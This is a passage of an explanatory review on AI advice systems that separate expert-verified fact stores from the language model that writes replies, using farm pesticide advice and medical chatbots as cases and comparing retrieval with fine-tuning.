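# Separating fact retrieval from response writing in safety-critical AI advice

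## Why some advice systems keep facts and wording apart

AI advice systems answer practical questions in everyday language. Farmer.Chat, which the non-profit organisation Digital Green runs for smallholder farmers, has taken more than 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and researchers are designing similar chatbots for patients who have gone home after a stroke. These systems usually rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. The model can write fluently on almost any subject even when its figures are wrong, and a wrong figure for a pesticide or a medicine can do serious harm. Some designers therefore use one part of the system to supply short facts that experts have checked and another to rewrite them as a conversational reply.

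Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, describe Digital Green's version of this design. In one of their examples, the verified rate for the insecticide imidacloprid, in the formulation sold as 17.8 SL, is 0.5 ml per litre of water. A reply that recommends 5 ml per litre reads just as smoothly, but a farmer who followed it would apply ten times the dose, which could injure the crop, contaminate the surroundings and break safety rules. Singh and colleagues wrote the example to show an automatic checker what a serious contradiction looks like; it is not an error they observed in a model. In their test on 200 pesticide questions, doses more than double the recommended rate appeared at most two times under any set-up. But Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *KrishokTech*, present an advisory system for Bengali-speaking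 farmers and include a recorded draft on potato blight with a dose ten times above the permitted range. They do not explain how the figure got into the draft.

### The terms

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Gumaan (2025) distinguishes output that contradicts the model's source material from output that adds something not in it. The 5 ml dose is a contradiction, while a tip about neem oil is an addition if the facts behind the reply never mention it.

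In direct generation, one model writes the whole answer in a single step from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents, and one model then writes the answer with those documents included in its input. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that its output becomes more like them.

A verified fact is a short statement of advice that a qualified person has checked. Digital Green calls its verified facts "golden facts" and extracts them from answers that agronomists have corrected. The fact store is the maintained collection of verified facts. The fact stage produces the facts relevant to a question, and the stitching layer turns those facts into a reply. Some fact stages copy entries unchanged from a database. In Digital Green's system, a fine-tuned model generates facts it was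 trained on. Singh and colleagues describe this as "retrieving" facts, but the system consults no database at that point.

Three more terms need separate definitions because people often use them interchangeably. An answer is accurate if it agrees with the world, or with the best expert judgement available. It is faithful if it agrees with the facts that the writer received, whether or not those facts are true. It is complete if it contains everything the user needs, including conditions and warnings. Suppose someone mistyped 0.5 ml as 5 ml in the fact store. A stitching layer that repeated 5 ml would be faithful but dangerously inaccurate. If it wrote 0.5 ml, the answer would be accurate but unfaithful, and nobody could rely on it to correct the next error. A reply can also put someone at risk even if every sentence is true, for example by giving the right dose but omitting the waiting period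 before harvest.

### One question through both designs

Singh and colleagues use the worked example of a farmer who asks what to spray for brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect, in a rice field. Readers can follow this question through most of the two-stage design.

Errors can arise before anyone asks a question. An expert may have approved a wrong figure, or a correct one may have become outdated. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that pesticide approvals and resistance patterns change within one to three years.

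Then the system has to work out which crop the question is about, because a fact that an expert verified for potatoes may be bad advice for rice. This farmer names the crop, but 30 of the 200 Bengali treatment questions that Reza and colleagues collected did not. They also ran 400 deliberately awkward queries through an open search of their guidance passages. For 146 of those queries, at least one of the top five passages was about a different crop.

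For the planthopper question, the fact stage produces a list of six entries: the dose of 0.5 ml per litre; spraying at the base of the plants, where the young insects gather; spraying in the cool of the morning or evening; gloves and a mask; no harvest for 14 days; and storage away from children and food. A model that writes such a list from its training can get a number wrong or miss an entry. In testing, Digital Green's fine-tuned version of GPT-4o Mini, a small commercial model, covered about half of the facts in the expert answers, nearly twice as many as the same model without the extra training.

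The stitching layer receives the six facts and an instruction to write as a warm, experienced extension officer (an official who advises farmers), preserve every quantity and add nothing. It could still change a number, drop the waiting period or add a remedy. Singh and colleagues print a reply that keeps all six facts intact but also includes advice to consult an extension officer if the infestation is severe or persists. That advice is sensible, but it is not in the list of facts.

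Even a good reply can lose or misstate facts when it is shortened. Many farmers get advice by text message, and Reza and colleagues compared ways of shortening 100 long advisories to fit. Cutting the text off preserved the dose in 23 advisories. A language model preserved it in 89 but invented a value in one. A rule-based program that copied figures from the full answer preserved the dose in 94 and invented no values.

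In direct generation, one model receives the same question and writes the finished reply. It can make all the same mistakes: the wrong crop, a misremembered dose, a missing warning or an unfounded extra tip. These happen in a single step, so anyone checking the reply has only the finished paragraph, with no list of six facts to compare it with. RAG improves on this by providing documents for comparison, but one model still has to select from them, combine them and phrase the result. *Reason first, then respond* (Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this can go wrong in dialogue systems. The model may fuse parts of several documents into one false statement, or it may ignore the documents and give a generic reply.

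The two-stage design has more places for an error to enter than direct generation does, because the facts must be handed from the retrieval stage to the writing stage. Its advantage is that a person or a program can read those facts before the response is written and compare the response with them afterwards.

### What designers hope to gain

Easier auditing is probably the strongest reason to keep facts and wording apart, and regulation makes it matter in practice. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) analyses how European law would treat a chatbot for stroke survivors. Whether the chatbot counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, not its architecture. If it does, the manufacturer must demonstrate that it is safe, and how hard that is depends largely on how the chatbot produces answers. Clinicians can review every scripted answer in advance, but they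 cannot do this with free generation, and Marsfeldt and colleagues know of no purely generative model that has obtained a medical-device classification. They place a third kind of system between these two, which fetches an answer from a pre-approved repository and uses a language model, if at all, only to match, summarise or paraphrase. They call this RAG, although it is close to a fact store with a stitching layer on top. One such system, Prof. Valmed, was the first chatbot certified in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Traceability is still limited in these systems, because a paraphrase of an approved answer is a new text that no one has approved.

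Separation should also make errors easier to fix. If a dose changes, someone can edit the fact without changing the wording model. Reza and colleagues tested the update process by removing ten guideline passages from their index and putting them back. Rebuilding took a median of 0.2 seconds, and the restored index returned the same top five passages for all 400 test queries, without any change to the model that writes the answers. The test did not check whether new guidance is right. Digital Green's design gets less of this benefit than its outline suggests, because its facts are stored in a trained model that must be retrained to correct them. Singh and colleagues themselves recommend RAG where knowledge changes often or where users need to trace a claim to its source.

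Separating the stages may also let engineers improve each one independently. Singh and colleagues improved the facts through fine-tuning and the tone through a written prompt, and they could swap one stitching model for another without retraining the fact stage. When a single model does both jobs, training it to give friendlier replies may also change the factual content of those replies.

Finally, a small, cheap model may be enough if another part of the system has already settled the facts. The clearest evidence comes from the sleep-tracking system in *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026). Ordinary program code compares a night's measurements with the user's baseline, picks the one worth mentioning and determines which explanations the logged evidence supports. A language model then writes up the result. Over 280 nights of data and six models, on average 0.7% of the numerical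 claims were wrong or unsupported. GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.4%, though Sonnet cost about forty times as much per night. When the same six models had to do the analysis and the writing in one call, with rules and worked examples to help, the error rate ranged from 3.4% to 38.9%. The result is impressive, but the task suits the design because the facts come from arithmetic on sensor readings, whereas no formula gives the right treatment for planthopper. The study also measured agreement with its own reference pipeline, which doesn't show that the medical advice was good.

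### The last step is still a language model

All of these benefits depend on the stitching layer not changing the facts, but that layer is the same sort of program whose unreliability prompted the split. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* that fluent text can still omit, alter or add to the facts in its source data. In their tests, smaller models were generally less faithful to the data, which weakens the case for using a cheaper model in this layer.

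Cheng and colleagues found that even the format in which evidence reaches the writer matters. In one variant, they kept every upstream calculation in code but let a language model prepare the packet of evidence for the writer. Although the underlying facts were correct throughout, numerical errors rose from 0.7% to 4.8%, and about one output in ten gave an explanation that the evidence did not support.

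Some designers respond by giving the model a very limited role. *Project Hermes* (2026) describes a health-monitoring system in which clinical knowledge determines the content of each question to the user and the model only adapts the phrasing. If the model's version fails a validation check, the system sends the original template. The design assumes that a question can be rephrased without changing its meaning, and the fallback is for cases where the meaning does change.

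### Older systems with the same division

The split is much older than language models. Researchers who build programs that turn data into text have distinguished "what to say" from "how to say it" since at least 1977, according to *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017). The simplest way to handle the wording is a template, a sentence with blanks for the data. In March 2014 the Los Angeles Times used one to report a small earthquake near Beverly Hills within three minutes. Templates give their author full control over the output, but they are laborious to write by hand and work poorly when the text has to vary much, so a conversational adviser needs something more flexible.

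*Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (Reiter, 1994) compared five text-generation systems whose builders held quite different linguistic theories. All five had ended up with much the same structure. One module determined the content, later modules planned the sentences and produced the grammar, and information flowed in only one direction. Theorists had objected that wording can disturb content. In French, the pronouns *le* and *la* both shorten to *l'* before a vowel, so a program that chooses a pronoun before it knows the next word may produce an ambiguous sentence. Reiter granted the point but defended the pipeline on engineering grounds. Five modules in a row need four connections, whereas linking every module to every other takes twenty, and a builder has to debug each connection. Gatt and Krahmer call the broader difficulty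 a "generation gap", in which an early decision has consequences that appear only once the text is written. Length limits are one of their examples, and the farmer's truncated text message is a modern case.

The field then moved towards end-to-end neural systems, which turn data into text with few explicit steps in between. Some researchers soon put the steps back. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) had a network first plan what to mention and in what order, then write from the plan. Their system beat strong baselines. In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) compared end-to-end systems directly with systems that used explicit intermediate steps, and found that the latter produced better texts and handled unfamiliar inputs better. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024)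 counts eleven papers that used modular designs to deal with hallucinations, omissions and other errors.

In 2021, Adolphs and colleagues built a similar dialogue system called Knowledge to Response (K2R), which first generates a piece of knowledge relevant to the conversation and then writes a reply from it. Expert annotators found hallucinations in 7% of its replies, against 16% for a retrieval-augmented model that did both in one step, but they also found K2R less engaging (53% against 66%). In another experiment, the team joined a question-answering model to a dialogue model without retraining either one. The final reply contained the first model's answer for only 76% of the questions. Choosing, where possible, a candidate reply that contained the answer raised the figure to 96.8%. These models were small by present standards, and a current one would probably omit fewer answers.

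The team also gave K2R a made-up claim that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The reply described huskies as delivery dogs for Starbucks. It was faithful to the claim but inaccurate, and nothing in K2R's design could have corrected it, because no step has a person check the knowledge before the writing starts.

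## What a verified fact is and what splitting advice into facts can lose

In Digital Green's system, people check the knowledge before a response is written, because the golden facts come from answers that agronomists have corrected. Singh and colleagues require each fact to be atomic (one recommendation), non-conflicting (consistent with the other facts), actionable (something a farmer can do), unique (not a reworded copy of another fact) and complete (enough detail on dose, timing or method to carry it out). Atomicity and completeness are in tension, because removing details makes a fact more atomic but less complete.

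### From a farmer's question to a stored fact

The questions come from Farmer.Chat. Software groups them by meaning, and the team focuses on the roughly 20% of question types that make up 70% of the volume. Reviewers also get questions on neglected topics, those the model answered with low confidence, and anything an earlier reviewer flagged.

Four experts with five to ten years' experience, including extension officers, NGO agronomists and farmer trainers, review the model's answers. They score each answer for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, mark the passages that need correcting, and write a revised version. They often add local details, such as which pesticide formulations are approved in Bihar. Two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles any disagreement of more than one point on the five-point scale. To check whether anyone's standards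 have drifted, the team fills another 10% of the queue with answers it has already scored. The team excludes any response that recommends a banned pesticide or omits a required safety instruction.

A model then extracts the facts in three steps. First, it merges recommendations that differ only in wording, which shrinks the set by about 15%. Second, it looks for conflicting doses, timings or instructions and grades each conflict by severity, and serious conflicts go back to the experts. Finally, it writes each remaining recommendation as a minimal statement. The study extracted 110,723 facts from 11,966 corrected answers covering 60 crops in Bihar. Singh and colleagues report an average of 9.23 facts per answer, although their totals give 9.25.

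### What "verified" covers

The experts verified the answers, but Singh and colleagues describe no step where an expert reads the facts the model extracted, except for the serious conflicts. They also report no error rate for the extraction.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) use language models to break medical conclusions into atomic facts, including a step that rewrites facts that have lost a reference, a comparison or a condition. Two doctors checked 469 of the results and judged 96.4% faithful to the source and 96.0% complete. As a rough estimate, at the same rates Digital Green's store would contain about 4,000 facts that misstate the expert's answer and 4,400 that lack something they need. The real numbers could be higher or lower because the material and the prompts differ, but even a small error rate in a store this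 large would mean thousands of faults that no expert has seen.

The larger training sets use "verified" even more loosely. To cover rare pests and neglected crops, Digital Green adds synthetic material from extension manuals, video transcripts, web searches and the direct output of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The same three steps turn this material into facts. Each fact is then scored for agreement with authoritative sources, completeness and actionability, and the team drops any fact that falls below a threshold on any of these. Singh and colleagues do not say that experts read the remaining facts, and they describe part of the mixed data as "semi-verified". The largest set has 130,000 examples, of which at most about 12,000 can come from the expert-corrected answers.

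Even a fact that an expert has read may be right in general but wrong for the person asking. In *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged 2,524 short passages from medical answers twice, once as general statements and once for the patient or question at hand. The two judgments differed for 124 passages (4.9%), mostly where the question described a particular patient.

### The neem-oil example

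The prompt that Singh and colleagues use for extraction includes a worked example. The original instruction is to apply neem oil at 3 ml per litre, in the early morning, every seven days, against aphids, during flowering. The model has to turn this into four facts:

- neem oil at 3 ml per litre for aphids
- apply early morning
- repeat every 7 days
- during flowering stage

Only the first fact names the product. Retrieved alone, "apply early morning" could refer to a fertiliser, a fungicide or any insecticide in the store, and for some of them it would be bad advice. Elsewhere in the same paper, a sample answer about aphids in mustard recommends spraying the insecticide dimethoate in the evening to avoid killing pollinators. A farmer who used the neem-oil timing for dimethoate would miss that precaution. "Repeat every 7 days" omits both the product and the growth stage to which the advice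 was limited. The same prompt requires every fact to be independently verifiable, but an agronomist could not verify "apply early morning" without knowing the product.

Splitting fertiliser advice into separate facts can make the dose ambiguous. Singh and colleagues' example of a golden fact keeps the amount and timing together, specifying a first urea dose of 60 kg per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. But their extraction prompt takes an instruction to apply 120 kg per hectare in two split doses, at 21 and 45 days, and separates the total, the splitting and the two dates into different facts. If the fact about splitting goes missing, a farmer could reasonably apply 120 kg on each date, which is double the intended amount. The paper's introduction also omits the split in an example of good advice that reads "120 kg of Urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days".

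The planthopper list from the previous section has a milder version of the same fault. Its item on the waiting period covers rice harvested within 14 days of "pesticide application", with no mention of imidacloprid. A farmer using a product with a longer waiting period could get the 14-day one instead.

Digital Green trains its model to produce all the facts for a question at once, so related facts will often appear together. But the fine-tuned model covers only about half of the expert facts. If each of the four neem-oil facts had an even chance of appearing, independently of the others, all four would appear together one time in sixteen. The real odds should be better, because facts from the same answer are probably more likely to appear together than that assumes, but the model can still give a dose without its interval.

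Facts seem to be split this finely for the sake of evaluation. Singh and colleagues use one prompt both to prepare training data and to mark answers, and they object that merged facts make precise scoring impossible. Small pieces do help with marking, because a marker can see that an answer got the dose right and the interval wrong. Medical evaluators split text in the same way. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, the marking prompt counts an instruction to take metoprolol once a day and not to stop it suddenly as two claims. This is sensible for marking, when the whole conversation is available, but in a store of facts it would leave a heart drug's dose and its main warning in separate entries.

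### How small a fact should be

There is no agreed definition of an atomic fact. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) compared how people and language models split German administrative documents into facts. Agreement remained erratic even after the written guidelines had been revised several times. Annotators differed over how finely to divide sentences with "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depends on it. The models often left conditions out. Schmidt and colleagues describe a trade-off in which making facts independent makes them wordy, while simplifying them obscures how they depend on one another.

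The number of claims also depends heavily on the splitting method. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites earlier measurements in which one technique found an average of 20.2 claims in a biography and another found 32.9. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap in medicine, where three methods run on the same 300 answers averaged 28.6, 13.6 and 3.9 claims per answer. A manual check of the claims from three answers found that the method with the most claims had dropped a condition or modifier from 17 of 75, and MedScore's own prompt, which tells the model to keep conditions, from 4 of 39. The method with the fewest claims dropped none, but it produced only ten claims from those three answers and extracted nothing from 15% of the full set. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about what a doctor may recommend *if* certain tests are rare became the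 flat claim that the tests are rare.

Gunjal and Durrett's remedy is the molecular fact, a claim that stands on its own with as little added as possible. The first criterion, decontextuality, is that the rewritten claim must mean by itself what the original meant in context. The second is minimality, under which the best of the rewrites that meet the first criterion is the one that the most documents fully support. For example, a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal in 1986 has to specify which Ann Jansson, and "the Swedish footballer" is enough. Her birthday and club would also identify her, but fewer documents mention them, so the claim would be harder to confirm.

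The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. Bare atomic claims averaged 7.6 words, and an automatic checker judged 68.7% of them correctly. Molecular claims averaged 15.0 words, and the checker judged 74.7% correctly. A cruder prompt for adding context raised accuracy slightly further, to 76.2%, but in a hand check of 25 claims only 16% of its rewrites were minimal, compared with 52% of the molecular ones. The test covers only biographies, where the missing context is usually who someone is. In pesticide advice, it is more likely to be when to use the product, how much to use and in what circumstances not to use it.

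Iqbal and colleagues come closer to that case. Their annotators regrouped 5,755 atomic medical claims into the 2,524 passages mentioned above. They merged lists, chains of cause or condition, and conclusions with the findings behind them. They kept unrelated facts apart, partly so that true claims would not mask a false one. The team then tested how well GPT-5.4 spotted the false claims. For chains of cause or condition, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 0.304 on atomic claims to 0.387 on passages. Rewriting each atomic claim to stand alone, without grouping, recovered just 26% of the gain on passages that needed merging, so better wording explains only part of the benefit. Good grouping is hard to automate, though. With one automatic method, four of the six models tested did worse than on atomic claims.

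### Keeping a dose with its conditions

For an advice store, these results support keeping a dose in the same record as anything that would change the amount or make the treatment wrong (its contraindications). The neem-oil instruction and the urea schedule would then each be one fact. The planthopper record would hold the product and its strength, the dose, the crop and pest, where and when to spray, and the 14-day wait. Advice to store pesticides away from children can stand alone because it applies to all pesticides.

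Another reason for the rule is that a warning stored separately may have little in common with the question that should retrieve it. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *PACE*, built synthetic stores of personal facts, averaging 2,035 facts each, and wrote requests that looked harmless until one combined about four of those facts. For instance, someone asks for a seafood restaurant, and a separate entry records that the friend who is coming has a shellfish allergy. They found that searching with the request alone rarely turns up the decisive facts. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) reports a similar problem with a store of medical facts. Of 16 failures that the team traced, 15 happened because the search missed a necessary fact that was in the store.

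The obvious drawback is duplication, which makes the store harder to maintain. If 50 records repeat the same waiting period and the regulator lengthens it, someone has to change all 50, and any record they miss will contradict the others. Storage is less of a concern. If Digital Green's facts doubled in length as Gunjal and Durrett's did, the whole store would grow from roughly 0.8 million words to 1.7 million. It would be better to keep each shared condition once and link the relevant records to it, so that the system assembles the full text when it fetches the dose. This works for a database, but a model that recalls facts from its training has no links to follow, so its training examples would have to repeat the conditions in full.

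Some existing formats would suit an advice store. In *TriQua* (2026), a fact consists of a base statement with qualifiers attached, and a separate check looks for qualifiers attached to the wrong statement. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) keeps the exact text of each medical recommendation and adds fields for the population, the strength of the evidence and the goal. Its prompt lets a model infer a field that the guideline does not state, which would be risky in an advice store because a reader could mistake a guess about who should get a treatment for part of the guideline. Requiring exact wording does not guarantee that a recommendation's conditions stay together. The prompt in *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (2025) requires text identical to the guideline but also tells the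 model to split any sentence with several conditions into separate statements.

Longer records are harder to check. A reviewer who sees a correct dose may approve the record without noticing that the interval next to it is wrong, so each field should require separate approval. Evaluators can still split copies of the records to score an answer piece by piece.

### Regional variants and expired approvals

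A fact about a dose has to include the conditions under which it applies, including the region. Singh and colleagues found that basic principles, such as nutrient ratios, transfer between countries, but that rice pest advice differs substantially between Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and regulations differ. They suggest a shared core of facts, supplemented with regional facts about approved products, planting calendars and soils.

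The system then has to choose the right overlay, and similarity search is poor at that. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) studies questions with a near-miss answer, one that fits everything in the question except a qualifier. A question about the original Broadway cast of *Wicked* retrieves pages that mention Ariana Grande, who was in the film, more often than Kristin Chenoweth, who was in the show. Accuracy fell as the near-miss became more prominent in the retrieved text. Similarly, a search of a store with a hundred thousand facts from Bihar and a few thousand from Kenya could easily return Bihar facts for a question about Kenya.

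Reza and colleagues had this problem with crops. Adding the right crop to the search reduced the number of queries that retrieved passages about another crop only from 146 to 121, out of 400 awkward queries. A filter that removed passages naming only other crops reduced the count to zero, as measured by the filter's own list of crop names. But when the team read 30 of the filtered results, four still included text about carrots, sweet potatoes or forest trees, which were not on the list. A hard filter on region would probably help too, but it would depend just as much on complete labels.

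Old and new versions of the same rule are even harder to separate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. A similarity search rates both versions as about equally good matches for a question. The paper cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, that tracks versions explicitly and answered 90% of such questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated medical documents led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without documents. Filtering by date reduced these errors, but only when the dates were reliable.

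A fact store should therefore record when an expert approved each fact and when it is due for review. Because pesticide approvals and resistance patterns change quickly, a pesticide record might need a review every year, while advice on plant spacing could wait much longer. When an approval is withdrawn, the system should block the old record rather than just rank it lower, because a search that finds nothing better may still return a low-ranked record. Singh and colleagues say that Digital Green's published design does not model how current its knowledge is, and they propose version tracking as future work.

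### When experts disagree

Digital Green's reviewers agree on doses and application rates more than 90% of the time. They disagree more often on questions such as timing or whether to use organic or chemical treatment, where Singh and colleagues think both sides often have a legitimate case. In those cases the team flags both answers as valid. The contradiction check also allows two different methods for the same goal.

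Missing conditions make real disagreements hard to recognise. The paper's neem-oil example uses 3 ml per litre for aphids, while its mustard example uses 5 ml. Under the paper's rules, two doses that do not overlap are a serious contradiction. Both figures are illustrations and may not be in the store, and both could be right, since crops, infestations and the strength of neem products vary. An expert could tell whether the doses conflict only if the record included those details. Splitting can also make compatible advice look contradictory. For example, "apply early morning" and "spray in the evening" seem incompatible until one knows that they refer to different products.

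### Provenance and tampering

When a fact looks doubtful, someone has to be able to trace it to its source. Singh and colleagues keep a record of every scoring decision and attach the original source to each synthetic fact, so they can recheck the fact if the source changes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The team encoded the guidelines' tables, figures and boxes by hand, compared the entries side by side with the original, and recorded each one's exact location. If an answer contradicts an entry, they can be confident that it contradicts the guideline and not a copying mistake. Their store has only 627 records, but four experts could not do the same for 110,723 facts, though they might manage it for the ones that contain doses, waiting periods or bans.

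Deliberately changing a dose would do the same harm as mistyping it. Singh and colleagues do not discuss tampering, but ordinary database security provides much of the protection needed. Few people should be able to edit the store, and a change to a dose or a waiting period should require a second expert's approval. Editors should not be able to alter the log of changes. If each approved record had a digital signature, the system could reject any record changed afterwards, and the team could restore it from a clean backup.

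Facts from the web need extra caution because anyone can publish a page that Digital Green's synthetic pipeline might pick up. They should stay out of the live store until an expert has read them. Reza and colleagues compare the doses in their system's drafts with officially permitted ranges, and the same check would catch many bad entries in a store, whether they came from attacks or typing errors. The ranges would have to be kept where the store's editors cannot change them. If models are trained on the facts, the team also needs to know which version of the store each model learned from, so that it can withdraw every model trained on a corrupted record.

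## Looking facts up and recalling them from a trained model

A well-kept fact store helps a farmer only if the system's answer comes from it, as it does with lookup. A program converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the lists already computed for every stored fact. Many programs also count the words that the question and each fact share, giving rare words more weight. The program then copies out the closest matches unchanged.

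A fine-tuned model recalls facts by generating them from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, just as it generates any other text. It does not search a store of facts. Digital Green's fact stage works this way, so the facts it outputs are not guaranteed to be in the store. The model may reproduce a stored fact exactly, reword one, merge two, or write a new one in the same style.

### How Digital Green trains its fact model

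Each training example pairs a farmer's question with the golden facts from the corrected answer. Singh and colleagues used 9,572 of their 11,966 pairs for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the listed facts a more likely output for each question. The team wanted the model to cover as many of the golden facts as possible and to give exact values instead of cautious ranges. The output must also follow a fixed structure so that a program can separate the facts before the stitching layer receives them.

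The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this cuts the number of trainable weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss in quality. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model replaces it with

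W + (α/r) × BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The product BA is the same size as W, but far fewer numbers determine it. Digital Green set the rank r to 8 and the scaling factor α to 16, so the model adds the correction BA at double strength. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training would adjust about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The team ran three epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 16, which comes to about 1,800 updates for the expert-corrected set.

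These settings may not apply to all the models. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o versions through OpenAI, whose service does not normally let customers choose a rank. Coverage of the expert facts rose only from 13.4% to 15.1% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small. Another possible reason is the position of the extra matrices. The paper cites evidence that models store facts mainly in their MLP layers, which process each word separately, but the matrices it lists belong to the attention layers, which combine information across words.

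Three passes may also be too few to teach a model something new. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on 117 recent news articles. The model learned little from two passes through the articles alone, but much more when the training data also included many rewordings of each article. Digital Green merges reworded facts, which keeps the store tidy but may remove repetition that would help a model learn.

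### Does fine-tuning add knowledge or bring it out?

Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly "unlocks" knowledge that the model already has. They cite *Inside-Out* (2025) for the estimate that language models hold about 40% more factual knowledge than they express. *Inside-Out* also describes an extreme case in which a model knew an answer perfectly, by the study's measure, but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated attempts.

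If unlocking does explain the improvement, it weakens the claim that the output is verified, because knowledge from a model's original training comes from text that no agronomist has checked. Singh and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning a smaller model may make it rely less on what it learned before, which is nearly the opposite explanation. They do not test either one.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled experiment on this question. To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2 could already produce, they asked it for each one 170 times with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

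The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the unknown facts as well, but its answers to other questions got worse. A simple formula fitted the results closely:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

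K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. In a set that is half unknown, learning the unknown half should lower accuracy by about four percentage points, and measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on questions the model had previously always answered correctly. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on these questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

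Later research suggests a mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that once a model has learned a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that fact as an answer, even in unrelated contexts. A model giving farm advice might then attach a newly learned dose to the wrong product.

Digital Green may have avoided most of this damage by stopping after three epochs, but its model may not have learned many new facts either. The comparison is rough, because Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short factual answers. Fine-tuning did help PaLM 2 with facts that it had previously got right only some of the time. Accuracy on these was 69.9% after training on other facts of this kind and 60.1% after training on facts it already got right consistently. General crop advice probably falls into the category that PaLM 2 improved on. The experts'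 local corrections, such as which formulations are approved in Bihar, are much less likely to be in the model already, and they are a large part of the reason for employing experts.

### Direct tests of RAG against fine-tuning

Singh and colleagues did not compare their system with RAG. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) compared RAG with fine-tuning at BMW in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, using four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They generated 13,936 training questions and 1,417 test questions from car manuals, and a similar set from quality-control tickets. They fine-tuned each model on the training questions, and separately let the original models search the source text. GPT-4o graded the answers, and RAG consistently gave more correct ones than fine-tuning. The experiment used a similar number of training questions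 to Digital Green's and also tested the models on questions they had not seen.

Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (*Medical LLMs*, 2025) also found that RAG beat fine-tuning on medical questions for most of the five small models they tested. They scored answers by similarity to a reference text, which is a weak test of whether a dose is right. In Abonizio and colleagues' news experiment, fetching the best-matching article worked almost as well as supplying the correct one, but fetching article fragments worked much less well.

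Fine-tuning has also outperformed RAG in some comparisons. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on events that happened after their original training. Accuracy was about 28–33% without help, 65–75% with RAG and 81–88% after fine-tuning on questions and answers. But every question had four answer options, and only the fine-tuned models had practised choosing between options. A farmer asking about a dose would not supply any. In *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 2.92 on questions about technical standards, against 2.29 for a plain model, while adding a form of RAG raised the plain score by only 0.33. The fine-tuned model was also more than twice as fast as the RAG system. But it was a different size from the plain model, so training may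 not account for the whole difference.

The methods can be combined, and Sturm and colleagues cite an earlier study of agricultural questions in which fine-tuning plus RAG did best. The quality of the search still matters. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, four clinically fine-tuned models averaged 67% without retrieval. Conventional RAG did not significantly improve that average, but a multi-step search raised it to 75%.

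This evidence favours looking up doses, waiting periods and approvals over recalling them from a trained model. Lookup did better in the tests most like Digital Green's task, and the main exceptions have obvious confounders. None of the studies used short verified facts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Digital Green has published its expert-checked questions and answers, which other researchers could use to compare the two methods on such facts.

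### Sources, updates, cost and offline use

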